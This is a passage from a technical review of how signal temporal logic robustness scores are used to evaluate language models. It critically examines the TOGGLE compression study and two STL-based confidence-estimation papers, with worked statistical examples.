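If failures at each step were independent, the model would need a pass rate of about 99.99% per step to satisfy an "always" property on 95% of 512-step traces. Real failures tend to cluster, so more traces would pass at the same per-step rate, but longer traces would still be more likely to fail. "Always" therefore favours a model that writes short answers over one that writes long answers of the same quality, while "eventually" favours the longer answers.

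One remedy is to score every model over the same number of steps. This works well for fixed texts, but if the models generate their own text, some answers will end early, and the evaluator has to report how many did. Another remedy is to report the share of traces still free of violations after 50, 100, 200 and 400 steps, which shows how the risk of a violation grows with length.

The worst-case robustness over a dataset tends to fall as prompts are added. If a model violates a formula on 1% of prompts, a random set of 100 will contain at least one violation 63% of the time, and a random set of 500 more than 99% of the time. Worst cases from datasets of different sizes are therefore not comparable. Adding prompts makes a satisfaction rate or a quantile more precise without systematically lowering it.

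### Requirements that are never triggered

An "if-then" requirement holds on any trace where its condition never occurs, which logicians call vacuous satisfaction. According to *Bounded Loops* (2026), which studies automatic completion checks for AI agents, Beer and colleagues described this problem for temporal formulas in 2001 and gave an efficient way to detect it. Commercial verification tools now routinely include this check, but *Bounded Loops* found no equivalent for the handwritten tests that most agent software relies on.

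Vacuous passes also distort average robustness scores. Under the recall formula from earlier, which uses +1 for a request for the user's name and −1 for no request, a conversation without a request scores +1. Suppose 90 of 100 conversations contain no request, and the model fails in the other 10, scoring −0.483 each time. The satisfaction rate is 90% and the mean score is 0.85, although the model never recalled a name.

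The problem is harder to spot when the condition is a threshold on a signal. For example, the recovery requirement from earlier applies only when coherence falls below 0.65. A text with a constant coherence of 0.79 scores +0.14, its distance from triggering the requirement. A text that dips and recovers may score +0.05, which partly measures the recovery, so averaging the two scores mixes different quantities.

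*Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) gives a simple test for vacuous passes when a requirement is that a request must lead to a response. The evaluator checks each trace against a second formula, which is true if the request never happens. Any trace that satisfies this formula passes the original one vacuously. The evaluator can then report how many traces triggered the requirement and what share of those passed, which is 0 out of 10 in the recall example.

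### Small shifts in time

The usual score does not measure the margin in time, which matters for requirements with deadlines. If a model adds "Certainly, here is a summary" to the start of its answer, every sentence after it shifts one step later.

Time robustness measures how far a signal can shift in time without violating the requirement. *Time-Robust Control for STL Specifications* (2021) defines separate margins for shifts in each direction. In *Spatiotemporal Robustness of Temporal Logic Tasks using Multi-Objective Reasoning*, Schön and Lindemann (2026) use the largest number of steps the signal can shift in either direction without a violation. They also show that reporting separate margins for values and timing can overstate how much a trace tolerates when both change together.

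Suppose an answer must reach a relevance score of at least 0.80 within five sentences, and its scores are 0.60, 0.82, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.95. The margin in values is 0.15, from the fifth sentence. The margin in time is three steps, because the second sentence could move to fifth place and still meet the deadline. But a delay of one to three steps pushes the 0.95 past the deadline, leaving a margin of only 0.02 from the second sentence. The answer can therefore tolerate a 0.15 drop in scores only if there is no delay.

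Schön and Lindemann therefore report the whole set of best combinations, here (0.15, 0) and (0.02, 3). Finding this set takes a lot of computation in general, so they also provide a faster method that may understate the tolerance but never overstates it. Time robustness adds little for TOGGLE's four formulas, because these formulas apply the same test to every step and contain no deadlines.

### What a finite dataset proves

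Suppose a model satisfies a formula on all N prompts in a dataset. If its true violation rate is p and the prompts are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ᴺ. The chance falls below 5% when p is above roughly 3/N, so 3/N is an upper limit on the violation rate with 95% confidence. For small datasets, the exact limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/N):

| Prompts, all passing | Upper limit on the violation rate |
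|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |

Model A's five passes are therefore compatible with a violation rate of up to 45%, and model B's four passes out of five with a rate of up to 66%. Five prompts are too few to establish which model violates the formula less often.

The calculation assumes that the test prompts come from the same source as the prompts the model will meet in use, so the limit doesn't apply when a user searches for a prompt that causes a violation. It also assumes that the prompts are independent, which is not true of many datasets. If 1,000 prompts consist of 20 variations on each of 50 templates, and all variations of a template pass or fail together, the dataset gives only as much information as 50 independent prompts, and the limit rises from 0.3% to about 6%. Sampling several responses to the same prompt has a similar effect,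 since it adds runs without adding prompts.

The limit also fails if the evaluator used the same prompts to choose the model. Suppose 200 candidate models each violate the formula on 5% of prompts. Each has a 0.6% chance of passing on all 100 prompts, but if their results are independent, there is a 70% chance that at least one will. An evaluator who picks that model and applies the 3/N rule will conclude that its violation rate is at most 3%. Candidates made from the same original model probably fail on many of the same prompts, which would lower the 70% chance but not remove the bias.

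If the list of 200 candidates is fixed in advance, a stricter calculation can allow for the selection by dividing the permitted 5% error by 200, which raises the limit for 100 prompts from 3% to 8%. This correction doesn't cover a search that uses earlier scores to choose the next candidate, as Khalil and Hoque's 200-step search does. The simplest solution is to set some prompts aside, choose the model without them, and use them once for the final test.

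### Guarantees about the score

The 3/N rule covers only whether a trace passes. Lars Lindemann and his co-authors have adapted two statistical methods for control systems, and both give guarantees about the robustness score itself.

One of them is conformal prediction. If a new prompt comes from the same source as N held-out prompts, then, apart from ties, its score is equally likely to take any of the N + 1 places in the ranking. The chance that it falls below the k-th lowest held-out score is therefore at most k/(N + 1). With 99 held-out prompts, the new score has at least a 95% chance of matching or exceeding the fifth-lowest score. With only the five scores for model A, a sixth prompt has at least an 83% chance of scoring 0.01 or more.

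In 2023, Lindemann, Qin and colleagues applied conformal prediction to runs that are still in progress. A prediction model estimates how the run will continue, and a program scores the predicted trace. The evaluator measures how much these predicted scores exceeded the true ones on earlier runs. If the excess was at most 0.08 in 95 of 99 earlier runs, a new run with a predicted score of 0.12 will score at least 0.04 with 95% probability. An evaluator could use the same calculation on half-finished text to stop an answer that is likely to violate a requirement.

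Conformal prediction needs no assumptions about the model or the shape of the score distribution. But its guarantee is an average over all prompts and all possible sets of held-out prompts. A 95% guarantee could mean 99% for short questions and 60% for long dialogues, if long dialogues are rare. A held-out set may also be unusually easy, which can set the limit too high. To be 95% confident that at least 95% of future prompts will reach the limit, an evaluator with 1,000 scores should use the 39th-lowest instead of the 50th-lowest.

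The other method uses risk measures, which come from finance. Lindemann, Jiang and colleagues treated the robustness score of a random run as a random variable and estimated bounds on its quantiles and tail averages from sampled runs. Bounding a quantile requires only independent samples, as in the example with 1,000 scores, but bounding a tail average also requires a known lowest possible score, because a few unseen prompts could score very low.

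Suppose 1,000 independent prompts all pass TOGGLE's coherence formula, and the lowest score is 0.01. With 95% confidence, at most 0.3% of future prompts score below 0.01. If the divergence is measured in bits, no prompt can score below −0.75. The average score over the worst 5% of prompts is then at least (0.3 × −0.75 + 4.7 × 0.01)/5, or about −0.04. Passing all 1,000 prompts therefore doesn't guarantee a positive average over the worst 5%, because a failure can score much further below zero than the lowest observed score is above it.

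### Software

Several free programs compute robustness scores. Kapoor (2025), in *Specification-Driven Planning for Safe Autonomy*, compares six Python packages and describes RTAMT as the most widely used. RTAMT can check both recorded and live signals, but it runs on CPUs, doesn't process signals in batches, and can't compute the gradients needed to train a model on the score. Of the six, only STLCG offers gradients, batches and GPU support. Its successor, STLCG++, evaluates all the steps of a signal in parallel instead of one after another.

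Chevallier and colleagues wrote the definitions for GradSTL in Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and generated the working code from them automatically, which reduces the risk of programming errors. Unlike STLCG and STLCG++, GradSTL also accepts signals with uneven time steps, though this rarely matters for text, where steps are usually just numbered. Two older tools, Breach and S-TaLiRo, mainly search for inputs that violate a requirement.

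Speed is not a concern for most of the formulas applied to language models so far. TOGGLE's formulas need only a minimum over each trace. Khalil and Hoque's search, which used RTAMT, took about 360 hours of GPU time for 800 candidate models, or 27 minutes each. They say evaluations are slow because each compressed model must be built and run.

More complicated formulas require care because tools may treat "until" and the end of a trace differently. Running a tool on a short trace with a known answer, such as the earlier worked example with its scores in descending order, will show which convention it follows.

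## A test case in model compression

TOGGLE uses robustness scores to decide how far to compress a language model so that it can run on an edge device, such as a phone, instead of a server. Khalil and Hoque search for the version of a model that needs the least computation while still satisfying the four formulas described earlier.

### Quantization and pruning

A quantizer replaces each weight with a whole number that takes fewer bits to store. In the standard form, given in *Learned Step Size Quantization* (Esser, McKinstry and colleagues, 2019), it divides the weight by a step size, rounds the result, and limits it to the available range. With 3 bits, the range is −4 to 3. If the step size is 0.1, a weight of 0.23 is stored as 2, which represents 0.2. A weight of 0.58 would round to 6, which is out of range, so it is stored as 3, which represents 0.3. A larger step size puts fewer weights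 out of range but rounds the rest more coarsely.

Pruning sets some weights to zero. Khalil and Hoque prune the weights with the smallest absolute values within a component, which is one of the groups of weights in a layer. A pruning ratio of 40% sets the smallest 40% of a component's weights to zero.

Each component has its own bit-width, from 2 to 16, and its own pruning ratio, from 0% to 50% in steps of 10 points, which gives 90 options per component. Even with only one component per layer, a 32-layer model would have more than 10⁶² possible configurations, too many to test exhaustively.

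### The search

Khalil and Hoque use Bayesian optimization, a search method for cases where each test is expensive. It relies on a surrogate model, which predicts the result of an untested configuration from the results so far and estimates how uncertain the prediction is. Each round has four steps:

1. The search proposes a configuration that looks cheap and likely to satisfy all four formulas.
2. The software builds the compressed model and runs it on the evaluation prompts.
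3. It computes the worst-case robustness for each formula.
4. It adds the results to the surrogate model, which then guides the next proposal.

After 200 rounds per language model, Khalil and Hoque keep every configuration whose worst-case robustness is at least zero on all four formulas. They call these configurations feasible.

They then choose three feasible configurations per model, called Strict, Optimal and Relaxed. These are the configurations that need the least computation to reach average preservation scores of about 99%, 95% and 85%, respectively. They describe these targets as arbitrary.

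### Models, data and results

The experiment covers GPT-2 (124 million parameters), DeepSeek-V2 7B, LLaMA 3 8B and Mistral 7B. The four searches took about 360 GPU hours on Nvidia A100 cards. The table shows the reduction in size and then the factor by which the estimated number of operations fell.

| Model | Strict | Optimal | Relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 15.0%, 1.2× | 43.8%, 2.0× | 60.9%, 2.8× |
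| DeepSeek-V2 7B | 18.8%, 1.3× | 48.1%, 2.1× | 65.0%, 3.0× |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 10.0%, 1.1× | 40.0%, 1.8× | 59.4%, 2.6× |
| Mistral 7B | 21.9%, 1.3× | 53.1%, 2.3× | 68.8%, 3.3× |

Mistral in Relaxed mode shrinks the most, from 14,000 to 4,368 megabytes. Its components average 7 bits per weight and 40% pruning. LLaMA in Strict mode shrinks the least, averaging 15 bits and 5% pruning, so it is almost the original model.

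Khalil and Hoque name three datasets for the four properties: LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict a word from a long passage; WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles; and TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common human falsehoods. They match datasets to properties with the word "respectively", which leaves one property without a dataset. They introduce contextual consistency as a property of dialogues, but none of the three datasets consists of dialogues. Their description of the setup omits the number of prompts and the length of the traces, both of which affect a worst-case score.

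TruthfulQA is an awkward choice for the factual accuracy formula, because the formula requires almost nothing of the compressed model on questions where the original model has learned a false answer.

### Scores close to zero

Khalil and Hoque plot the feasible configurations by cost and by worst-case robustness over all four formulas. The vertical axes stop at about 0.05 for GPT-2 and 0.06 for the other models. An unchanged copy of any model would score 0.25, the maximum for the coherence formula.

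Low scores are unsurprising for the most compressed configurations, because a search for the greatest compression tends to end near the limit. They are harder to explain for the Strict configurations. For example, LLaMA at 15 bits and 5% pruning keeps at most a quarter of the margin an unchanged copy would have, even though its average preservation score is about 99%.

A single token could account for this. If the original gives the correct token a probability of 0.10% and the compressed model gives it 0.075%, the factual accuracy score for the whole dataset is at most 0.05, however well the model does elsewhere. Alternatively, the plotted scores may come from a different calculation. Separate worst-case scores for each formula would help show which explanation is right, but Khalil and Hoque publish only the lowest of the four.

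The small margins also make the verdicts fragile, since a slightly harder prompt could turn a score of 0.02 into a failure.

### The threshold study

Khalil and Hoque also varied the thresholds for Mistral one at a time, keeping the other three at their defaults. For each setting, they report the cheapest configuration that satisfies the formulas:

| Quantity with a threshold | Loosest setting | Default | Strictest setting |
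|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence between next-token distributions | 0.35: 2.5× | 0.25: 2.3× | 0.15: 2.0× |
| Similarity of attention maps | 0.5: 3.1× | 0.7: 2.3× | 0.9: 1.5× |
| Similarity of hidden states | 0.5: 2.9× | 0.7: 2.3× | 0.9: 1.7× |
| Ratio of probabilities for the correct token | 0.5: 2.6× | 0.7: 2.3× | 0.9: 2.1× |

The attention threshold, which sets how similar the attention maps must be, limits efficiency the most, and Khalil and Hoque call it a significant bottleneck. Loosening it from 0.7 to 0.5 raises the reduction in operations from 2.3 to 3.1 times. They did not test whether the similarity of attention maps is connected to the recall of distant facts, so loosening the threshold might do no harm, or it might destroy the model's ability to use a long document.

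They also conclude that the factual accuracy threshold matters least. In their figures, though, it and the coherence threshold each change the reduction in operations by 0.5 between their loosest and strictest settings. The factual threshold has less effect per unit, because they moved it by 0.4 and the coherence threshold by only 0.2. But a unit of probability ratio isn't comparable to a unit of divergence, so the ranking means little.

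A more serious problem is that the study's claims about the default setting contradict each other. The study gives 2.3× as the best result that satisfies the formulas at the default thresholds, but according to its main results, the Relaxed version of Mistral reaches 3.3× and satisfies the same formulas at the same thresholds.

The conflict extends to the looser settings. A configuration that meets a threshold also meets any looser one, so the Relaxed version should remain available at every looser setting. The best result there should therefore be at least 3.3×, but the highest figure in the study is 3.1×.

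The most likely explanation is that Khalil and Hoque required an average preservation score of 95% throughout the study without saying so, since the default result of 2.3× and 53.1% matches Mistral's Optimal mode exactly. The figures would then be consistent, but they would show the effect of each threshold only on models that also meet the 95% target.

It is also unclear whether they ran new searches. At the average of 90 GPU hours per search, searching all sixteen non-default settings would have taken about 1,440 GPU hours, four times the total they report for the main searches. They could instead have reused the 200 Mistral configurations they had already tested, since changing a threshold only shifts the scores by a fixed amount. In that case the study would understate the gains from looser thresholds, because the original search was for models that met the default thresholds.

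### Estimated savings

Khalil and Hoque did not measure speed, memory use or energy on any device. They estimate the cost of a component as

number of weights × (1 − pruning ratio) × bit-width / 16,

multiplied by the length of the text and a constant. A component with 8 bits and 20% pruning costs 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 of the original, a 2.5-fold reduction.

The paper reports a 3.3× reduction in floating-point operations, but multiplying by a 7-bit number is still one multiplication. Only pruning removes operations, and removing 40% of them reduces the count by a factor of about 1.7 only if the hardware can skip zeros scattered irregularly through the weights. The rest of the reported reduction comes from counting a 7-bit operation as 7/16 of a 16-bit one. A chip without 7-bit arithmetic would not automatically achieve that reduction.

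A bit-width that is efficient in theory can be awkward to run on real hardware. In *ParetoQ*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compare models at 1 to 4 bits and find that 3-bit weights generally suit hardware less well than 2-bit weights. They wrote special code for 2-bit arithmetic on ordinary processors to measure its speed.

The size figures also depend on an assumption about the storage format, which Khalil and Hoque do not specify. At 7 bits per weight, Mistral would take up about 6,100 megabytes with the zeros included. To get near the reported 4,368, the file has to leave out the zeros and record their positions. One extra bit per weight would record the positions, giving an average of 0.6 × 7 + 1 = 5.2 bits per weight and a size of about 4,550 megabytes.

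The formula may not describe DeepSeek-V2 7B at all. The paper calls it a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights to process each token, but the formula counts every weight. The paper also lists the same original size and operations per token for this model as for Mistral, which uses all its weights for every token.

Khalil and Hoque name memory use and response time as goals for future work. By contrast, *AutoCompress* (2026) describes a pruning method that searches for models within limits on response time, throughput and memory, and checks the results on real GPUs.

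### Compression without retraining

Khalil and Hoque say that TOGGLE compresses models "without retraining or fine-tuning", but the two quantizers they name come from training methods. For 3 bits and above, they use Esser and colleagues' quantizer, whose step sizes are learned from the training loss while the weights are also trained. In the original image-recognition experiments, Esser and colleagues trained 2-, 3- and 4-bit networks for 90 passes through the data.

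They use a quantizer from *ParetoQ* for 2 bits. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned their models after quantization and found that accuracy stopped improving after about 10 billion tokens at 3 and 4 bits, and about 30 billion at 2 bits. They warn that quantizing a finished model without this fine-tuning often causes large losses below 4 bits.

TOGGLE's search took an average of 27 minutes per candidate, which leaves no time for training on that scale. Khalil and Hoque may have used the formulas with the initial step sizes instead of learning them. This would fit the phrase "without retraining", but the accuracy results for the two quantizers would then not apply to TOGGLE. Skipping the learning probably has little effect at 7 to 15 bits, where rounding errors are small, but it could have a large effect on any component at 2 or 3 bits. Khalil and Hoque report only the average bit-width for each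 model, which doesn't show whether any component was that low.

### No task accuracy and no rival method

Khalil and Hoque do not report how many questions or words the compressed models got right. LAMBADA and TruthfulQA both have standard accuracy measures, so they could have measured this on data they were already using. Without these figures, readers cannot check whether a model that satisfies the formulas still performs its tasks well.

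Bit-width alone doesn't show how much performance a compressed model has lost. Helcig and colleagues' compressed copy lost almost no accuracy on school mathematics at under 6 bits per weight. *AgentCompress* (Taha, Uddin and Alam, 2026) reports a much larger loss for LLaMA-2-70B at 8 bits, from 98.2% to 87.5% of research tasks completed. The models, methods and tasks all differ, so each compressed model needs its own test.

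The experiment also does not compare TOGGLE with other compression methods, or even with a simple uniform setting. Under TOGGLE's own formula for estimating computation, storing every weight in 8 bits without pruning cuts operations 2.0-fold and halves the size. This setting beats the Optimal version of LLaMA on both measures and gives a smaller file than the Optimal versions of GPT-2 and DeepSeek.

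The search could have proposed uniform 8-bit storage. One extra run per model would have shown whether this configuration satisfies the formulas and meets the 95% target for LLaMA. If it does, the search missed a better answer. If it doesn't, that would be good evidence that choosing settings for each component is worthwhile.

### "Formally verified"

Khalil and Hoque describe the selected models as "formally verified configurations" and claim formal guarantees for their behaviour. The specifications are formal, because each has an exact meaning and a program computes the scores without human judgement. But a score of at least zero establishes only that the compressed model stayed within the thresholds at every recorded step for every prompt in the evaluation datasets.

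In Donzé and Maler's terms, this is monitoring, not verification. The 3/N limit on violations for new prompts doesn't apply, because the search used the same prompts to select the models. "Monitored on the evaluation datasets" would be an accurate description.

The stronger wording has already spread. Taha and colleagues write that TOGGLE combines formal verification with quantization to maintain "logical consistency", but none of the four formulas tests whether statements are logically consistent.

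### Follow-up work

Khalil and Hoque presented TOGGLE at the 2025 ICCAD conference on computer-aided design. The public preprint, from December 2025, is still in its first version. No independent replication appears to exist. Taha and colleagues cite TOGGLE as related work but do not include it in their experiments. Khalil's *Publications* page links to the published paper but not to any code, so anyone replicating the work would have to reconstruct the missing details of the setup.

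The same page lists several related papers as under review. Spec2VLM applies specification-guided compression to models that process images and text. Its title describes the method as "hardware-aware", so it could address the lack of measured savings. FairCompress adds fairness and energy requirements, and VeriNAIS uses STL to search for network designs. Khalil also lists *The Singular Anchor*, a paper on attention sinks. It covers the dominance of the first token, which is directly relevant to the weakness of TOGGLE's attention formula.

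## Specifications learned from confidence during reasoning

Khalil and Hoque use STL to choose among compressed models, while researchers at the University of Florida and the University of Mannheim use it to predict whether a single answer is right. Their signal is the model's confidence at each step of its reasoning, and their formulas describe how that confidence changes, for example that it never drops sharply. A dip in confidence matters only if it helps identify wrong answers, so violating a formula is not a fault in itself, as it would be with an ordinary requirement.

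In *Temporalizing Confidence* (2025), Mao, Bisliouk and colleagues wrote their formulas by hand. In *Confidence over Time* (January 2026), Mao and colleagues used a program to learn the formulas from answers they already knew to be correct or incorrect.

### Three measures of a confidence estimate

- **Expected calibration error (ECE)** compares confidence with accuracy. The evaluator sorts the answers into bins by confidence and finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin. The ECE is the average gap, with each bin weighted by its number of answers.
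- **The Brier score** is the average of (c − y)², where c is the confidence in an answer and y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
- **AUROC** (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Lower values are better for the first two. Suppose a model gives ten answers, of which six are right, and two methods estimate the confidence in each:

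| Estimates | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 for all ten answers | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 for five right answers, 0.4 for one right and four wrong | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.92 |

The first method is perfectly calibrated but can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. For any model with accuracy p, a constant forecast of p has an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of p(1 − p), which is at most 0.25.

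An evaluator with some labelled answers can often lower the ECE by rescaling the confidence estimates. For example, if answers with a confidence of 0.95 are right only 60% of the time, the evaluator can replace 0.95 with 0.60. Rescaling leaves the AUROC unchanged as long as it keeps the answers in the same order of confidence.

### Hand-written constraints

In *Temporalizing Confidence*, Mao and colleagues tested Qwen-7B on 1,296 multiple-choice mathematics questions: 432 from the Gaokao, China's college entrance examination, and two rewrites of each by OpenAI's o1 model. They measured confidence in three ways, using token probabilities, Qwen-7B's evaluation of its own work, and a measure of internal consistency.

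They first reshape the signal, on the premise that a sudden rise in confidence after an uncertain step can mislead. The table applies their four rules to an invented signal of 0.90, 0.60, 0.95 and 0.97, with invented settings:

| Rule | Reshaped signal |
|---|---|
| Cap each value at the lowest earlier value plus 0.10 | 0.90, 0.60, 0.70, 0.70 |
| After a value below 0.70, replace a rise with the average of the two values | 0.90, 0.60, 0.78, 0.97 |
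| After a value below 0.70, cap the next value at 0.80 | 0.90, 0.60, 0.80, 0.97 |
| Blend each value equally with the average of earlier values | 0.45, 0.53, 0.73, 0.79 |

The last row follows the published formula, which divides the sum of the t − 1 earlier values by t. It therefore lowers even a constant signal, which is probably a mistake.

They then score the reshaped signal against one of three formulas, where c is the confidence at a step and Δ is its change from the previous step:

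- Eventually confident: F(c > τ)
- Always stable or increasing: G(Δ ≥ −ε)
- Locally smooth: G(|Δ| ≤ δ)

The confidence estimate is the robustness score, with negative scores set to zero. This score isn't naturally a probability. If τ is 0.70, the first formula can give at most 0.30, even when the model is certain. The third gives its maximum, δ, to any constant signal, even one that stays at 0.10. But Mao and colleagues choose τ, ε and δ by trying many values on labelled validation questions, so they can end up with settings that bring the estimates close to the model's accuracy even if the formula doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones.

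The table shows the ECE for some of the methods. Histogram binning replaces each confidence value with the accuracy of labelled answers that had similar confidence.

| Method | Token probabilities | Self-evaluation | Internal consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| One value per answer | 0.324 | 0.692 | 0.694 |
| One value, histogram binning | 0.139 | 0.095 | 0.185 |
| Average over steps | 0.141 | 0.542 | 0.603 |
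| Average after the first reshaping rule | 0.107 | 0.486 | 0.579 |
| Best of 15 STL variants | 0.114 | 0.076 | 0.056 |

STL does much better than the average in the last two columns, but the comparison is unfair because the average uses no labels. Histogram binning uses labels, and its self-evaluation result of 0.095 is close to the best STL result, given that it varied by 0.069 between runs. Mao and colleagues apply histogram binning only to the single value, not to the average over steps. With token probabilities, the reshaped average has a lower ECE than any STL variant.

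The Brier scores are less favourable to STL. Forecasting 50% for every answer gives a Brier score of 0.25, whatever the accuracy. The variant with the lowest ECE, 0.056, has a Brier score of 0.253, which is slightly worse. The paper's text gives this variant's Brier score as 0.056, but that figure is its ECE.

A constant forecast at the model's true accuracy might have a lower Brier score than every method in the paper. Confidence can't exceed 1, so if the model was overconfident throughout, an ECE of 0.692 implies an accuracy of at most 31%. A constant forecast would then score about 0.21 or less, while the lowest score in the paper is 0.218. However, the paper also gives an ECE of 0.465 for self-evaluation alongside some sample questions. That figure would allow an accuracy of up to 53%, so the comparison is uncertain.

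### Learning formulas from labelled answers

In *Confidence over Time*, the signal s is the average token probability in each segment of a response. Mao and colleagues don't use the probability of the whole response because it shrinks as the response gets longer. An average over the whole response would avoid this, but predictable filler words can dominate it.

Token probabilities may carry only limited information about correctness, however the formulas use them. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) found that standard confidence measures based on these probabilities stay above 0.8 whether or not the answer is right, and that their rank correlation with correctness was only 0.17.

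The program starts from 14 templates, which are formulas with blanks for the thresholds and time windows. Six of the patterns it found most often were:

| Pattern | Formula | Sign of |
|---|---|---|
| Never low | G(s ≥ μ) | right answer |
| High at the end | G(s ≥ μ) over the last k steps | right answer |
| Never drops sharply | G(Δ > −ε) | right answer |
| Eventually low | F(s ≤ μ) | wrong answer |
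| Low at the end | F(s ≤ μ) over the last k steps | wrong answer |
| Sharp drop | F(Δ ≤ −ε) | wrong answer |

For each template, the program searches for the thresholds and windows that best separate right from wrong answers. It converts the robustness score into a probability that the answer is right, then calculates a penalty, which is −log of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. A prediction of 90% has a penalty of 0.11 if the answer is right and 2.30 if it is wrong. The program chooses the settings with the lowest average penalty. If a template describes signs of a wrong answer, the program predicts the probability of an error instead.

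The program then builds longer formulas by computing the robustness score of a fitted formula at every step and treating the scores as a new signal. Applying "eventually" to that signal produces a nested formula, such as "at some point, confidence stays high for the next three steps". The program can also join formulas with "and" or "or". The 14 templates alone allow 91 pairs of each kind.

To turn a robustness score ρ into a final probability, Mao and colleagues use

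p̂ = 1 / (1 + e^(−(αρ + β))).

Here α controls how sharply the probability responds to the score, and β sets the score at which it crosses 50%. With α = 10 and β = 0, a score of +0.10 gives 73% and a score of −0.10 gives 27%. If a formula describes a sign of a wrong answer, the method subtracts its result from 1. The confidence estimate is a weighted combination of the results for all the formulas. During training, smooth versions of the minimum and maximum let the program adjust the thresholds gradually.

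The last three formulas in the table are the negations of the first three, apart from ties at the threshold. With the same threshold, the robustness score of "sharp drop" is the negative of the score of "never drops sharply". After the subtraction from 1, both can give the same prediction. The two lists therefore contain less independent information than their names suggest.

### Adapting the parameters to each question

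Mao and colleagues found that the best thresholds varied considerably between questions, especially on BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The full method therefore keeps the formulas fixed but sets the thresholds, time windows, α and β separately for each question. These values come from a hypernetwork, a neural network that generates the parameters of another model. Its inputs are the question and a summary of the signal, such as its mean, variance and slope.

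This flexibility makes the results harder to interpret. If the hypernetwork sets α close to zero, the robustness score no longer matters and β alone determines the probability. The hypernetwork could then predict accuracy from the question itself, for example by recognising an easy type of question. The version with the same parameters for every question can't do this, so it is the better test of the formulas.

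### Results on four benchmarks

The experiments used Qwen3-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3-8B. The benchmarks were SciQ (science questions), CLadder (questions about cause and effect), Gaokao mathematics and BBH. The table gives the ECE for Qwen3. Self-consistency measures how much several sampled answers agree, and InternalInspector estimates confidence from the model's internal states.

| Method | SciQ | CLadder | Mathematics | BBH |
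|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.055 | 0.200 | 0.150 | 0.339 |
| Self-consistency | 0.046 | 0.223 | 0.091 | 0.248 |
| InternalInspector | 0.368 | 0.236 | 0.064 | 0.337 |
| STL, same parameters for all questions | 0.005 | 0.057 | 0.082 | 0.057 |
| STL, parameters adapted to each question | 0.005 | 0.035 | 0.109 | 0.052 |

The adapted method cuts the ECE of the average token probability by more than 80% on CLadder and BBH. InternalInspector does better on mathematics, where adapting the parameters raises the ECE. Across the three models and four benchmarks, the adapted method has a lower ECE than all five existing methods in 8 of 12 cases. It needs only one response per question, whereas self-consistency needs several.

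Some of the published figures can't be right. The ECE cannot exceed the square root of the Brier score, but InternalInspector's reported ECE with Gemma on BBH is 0.995 and its Brier score is 0.001. Four of its twelve pairs of ECE and Brier scores break this rule.

The results for Gemma on SciQ also conflict. The figures for average token probability suggest that Gemma answered roughly half the questions correctly, while those for self-evaluation are possible only if it answered more than 90% correctly. The two methods may have been scored on different answers, so the comparison is unreliable. Llama's results on SciQ have the same problem.

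### Comparison with a constant forecast

The lowest ECE in the Qwen3 results is 0.005, on SciQ, but the AUROC there is 0.521, so the estimates barely distinguish right answers from wrong ones. InternalInspector's winning result on mathematics has an AUROC of 0.503. In both cases, the low ECE means little more than that the average estimate is close to the model's accuracy.

Comparing the Brier scores with p(1 − p) requires the accuracy p, which the published results allow a reader to estimate. If a method gives nearly the same confidence to every answer, its Brier score is close to ECE² + p(1 − p). Average token probabilities vary little, so subtracting ECE² from their Brier score gives an estimate of p(1 − p):

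| Qwen3 on | Implied accuracy | Constant forecast, Brier score | Adapted STL, Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 97% | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| CLadder | 74% | 0.190 | 0.172 |
| Mathematics | 81% | 0.155 | 0.154 |
| BBH | 60% | 0.239 | 0.224 |

On this estimate, the STL method beats a constant forecast by 6–9% on CLadder and BBH and is about level with it on the other two. The estimates for the constant forecast may be slightly too low, because right answers tend to have somewhat higher token probabilities. STL's real advantage could therefore be a little larger, but it would still be much smaller than the fall in ECE suggests.

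A separate study of the number of templates supports the same conclusion. Two templates did almost as well as sixteen. With 2, 10 and 16 templates, the AUROC was 0.610, 0.617 and 0.614, and the Brier score was 0.234 or 0.235 each time. These AUROC values mean that the confidence estimate ranked a right answer above a wrong one only 61–62% of the time.

### Do patterns of wrong reasoning transfer better?

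Mao and colleagues report that signs of wrong answers are more alike across benchmarks than signs of right answers. They measure this with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of formulas that two sets share by the number of different formulas in both sets together. The averages are:

| Model | Signs of right answers | Signs of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.47 | 0.81 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
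| Llama 3 | 0.53 | 0.74 |

The difference appears with all three models, but the index also depends on how many formulas the program can choose from. Two random choices of 5 formulas from a list of 6 share at least 4, for an index of at least 0.67, while two random choices of 5 from a list of 20 usually share only one or two. Comparing the results with the overlap expected by chance would show how much of the difference remains after accounting for list size.

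The negations also make the finding hard to explain. If a sharp drop indicates a wrong answer on every benchmark, the absence of one equally indicates a right answer. Any real difference must come from patterns without a counterpart in the other list, such as a signal that is low at one point and high at another, or from how the program selects formulas.

Mao and colleagues also tested transfer by learning formulas on BBH and using them on the other three benchmarks. Reusing only the signs of wrong answers gave a lower ECE than reusing the signs of both right and wrong answers in 8 of 9 cases. With Qwen3 on CLadder, for example, the ECE was 0.084 instead of 0.258. The AUROC rose in five cases and fell in four, never by more than 0.03. Dropping the signs of right answers therefore mostly corrected the scale of the estimates and did little to improve their ranking. Scale is likely to be a problem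 in transfer because a mapping learned on BBH, where Qwen3 is right about 60% of the time, will not suit SciQ, where it is right about 97% of the time.

### Does the movement of confidence add anything to its average?

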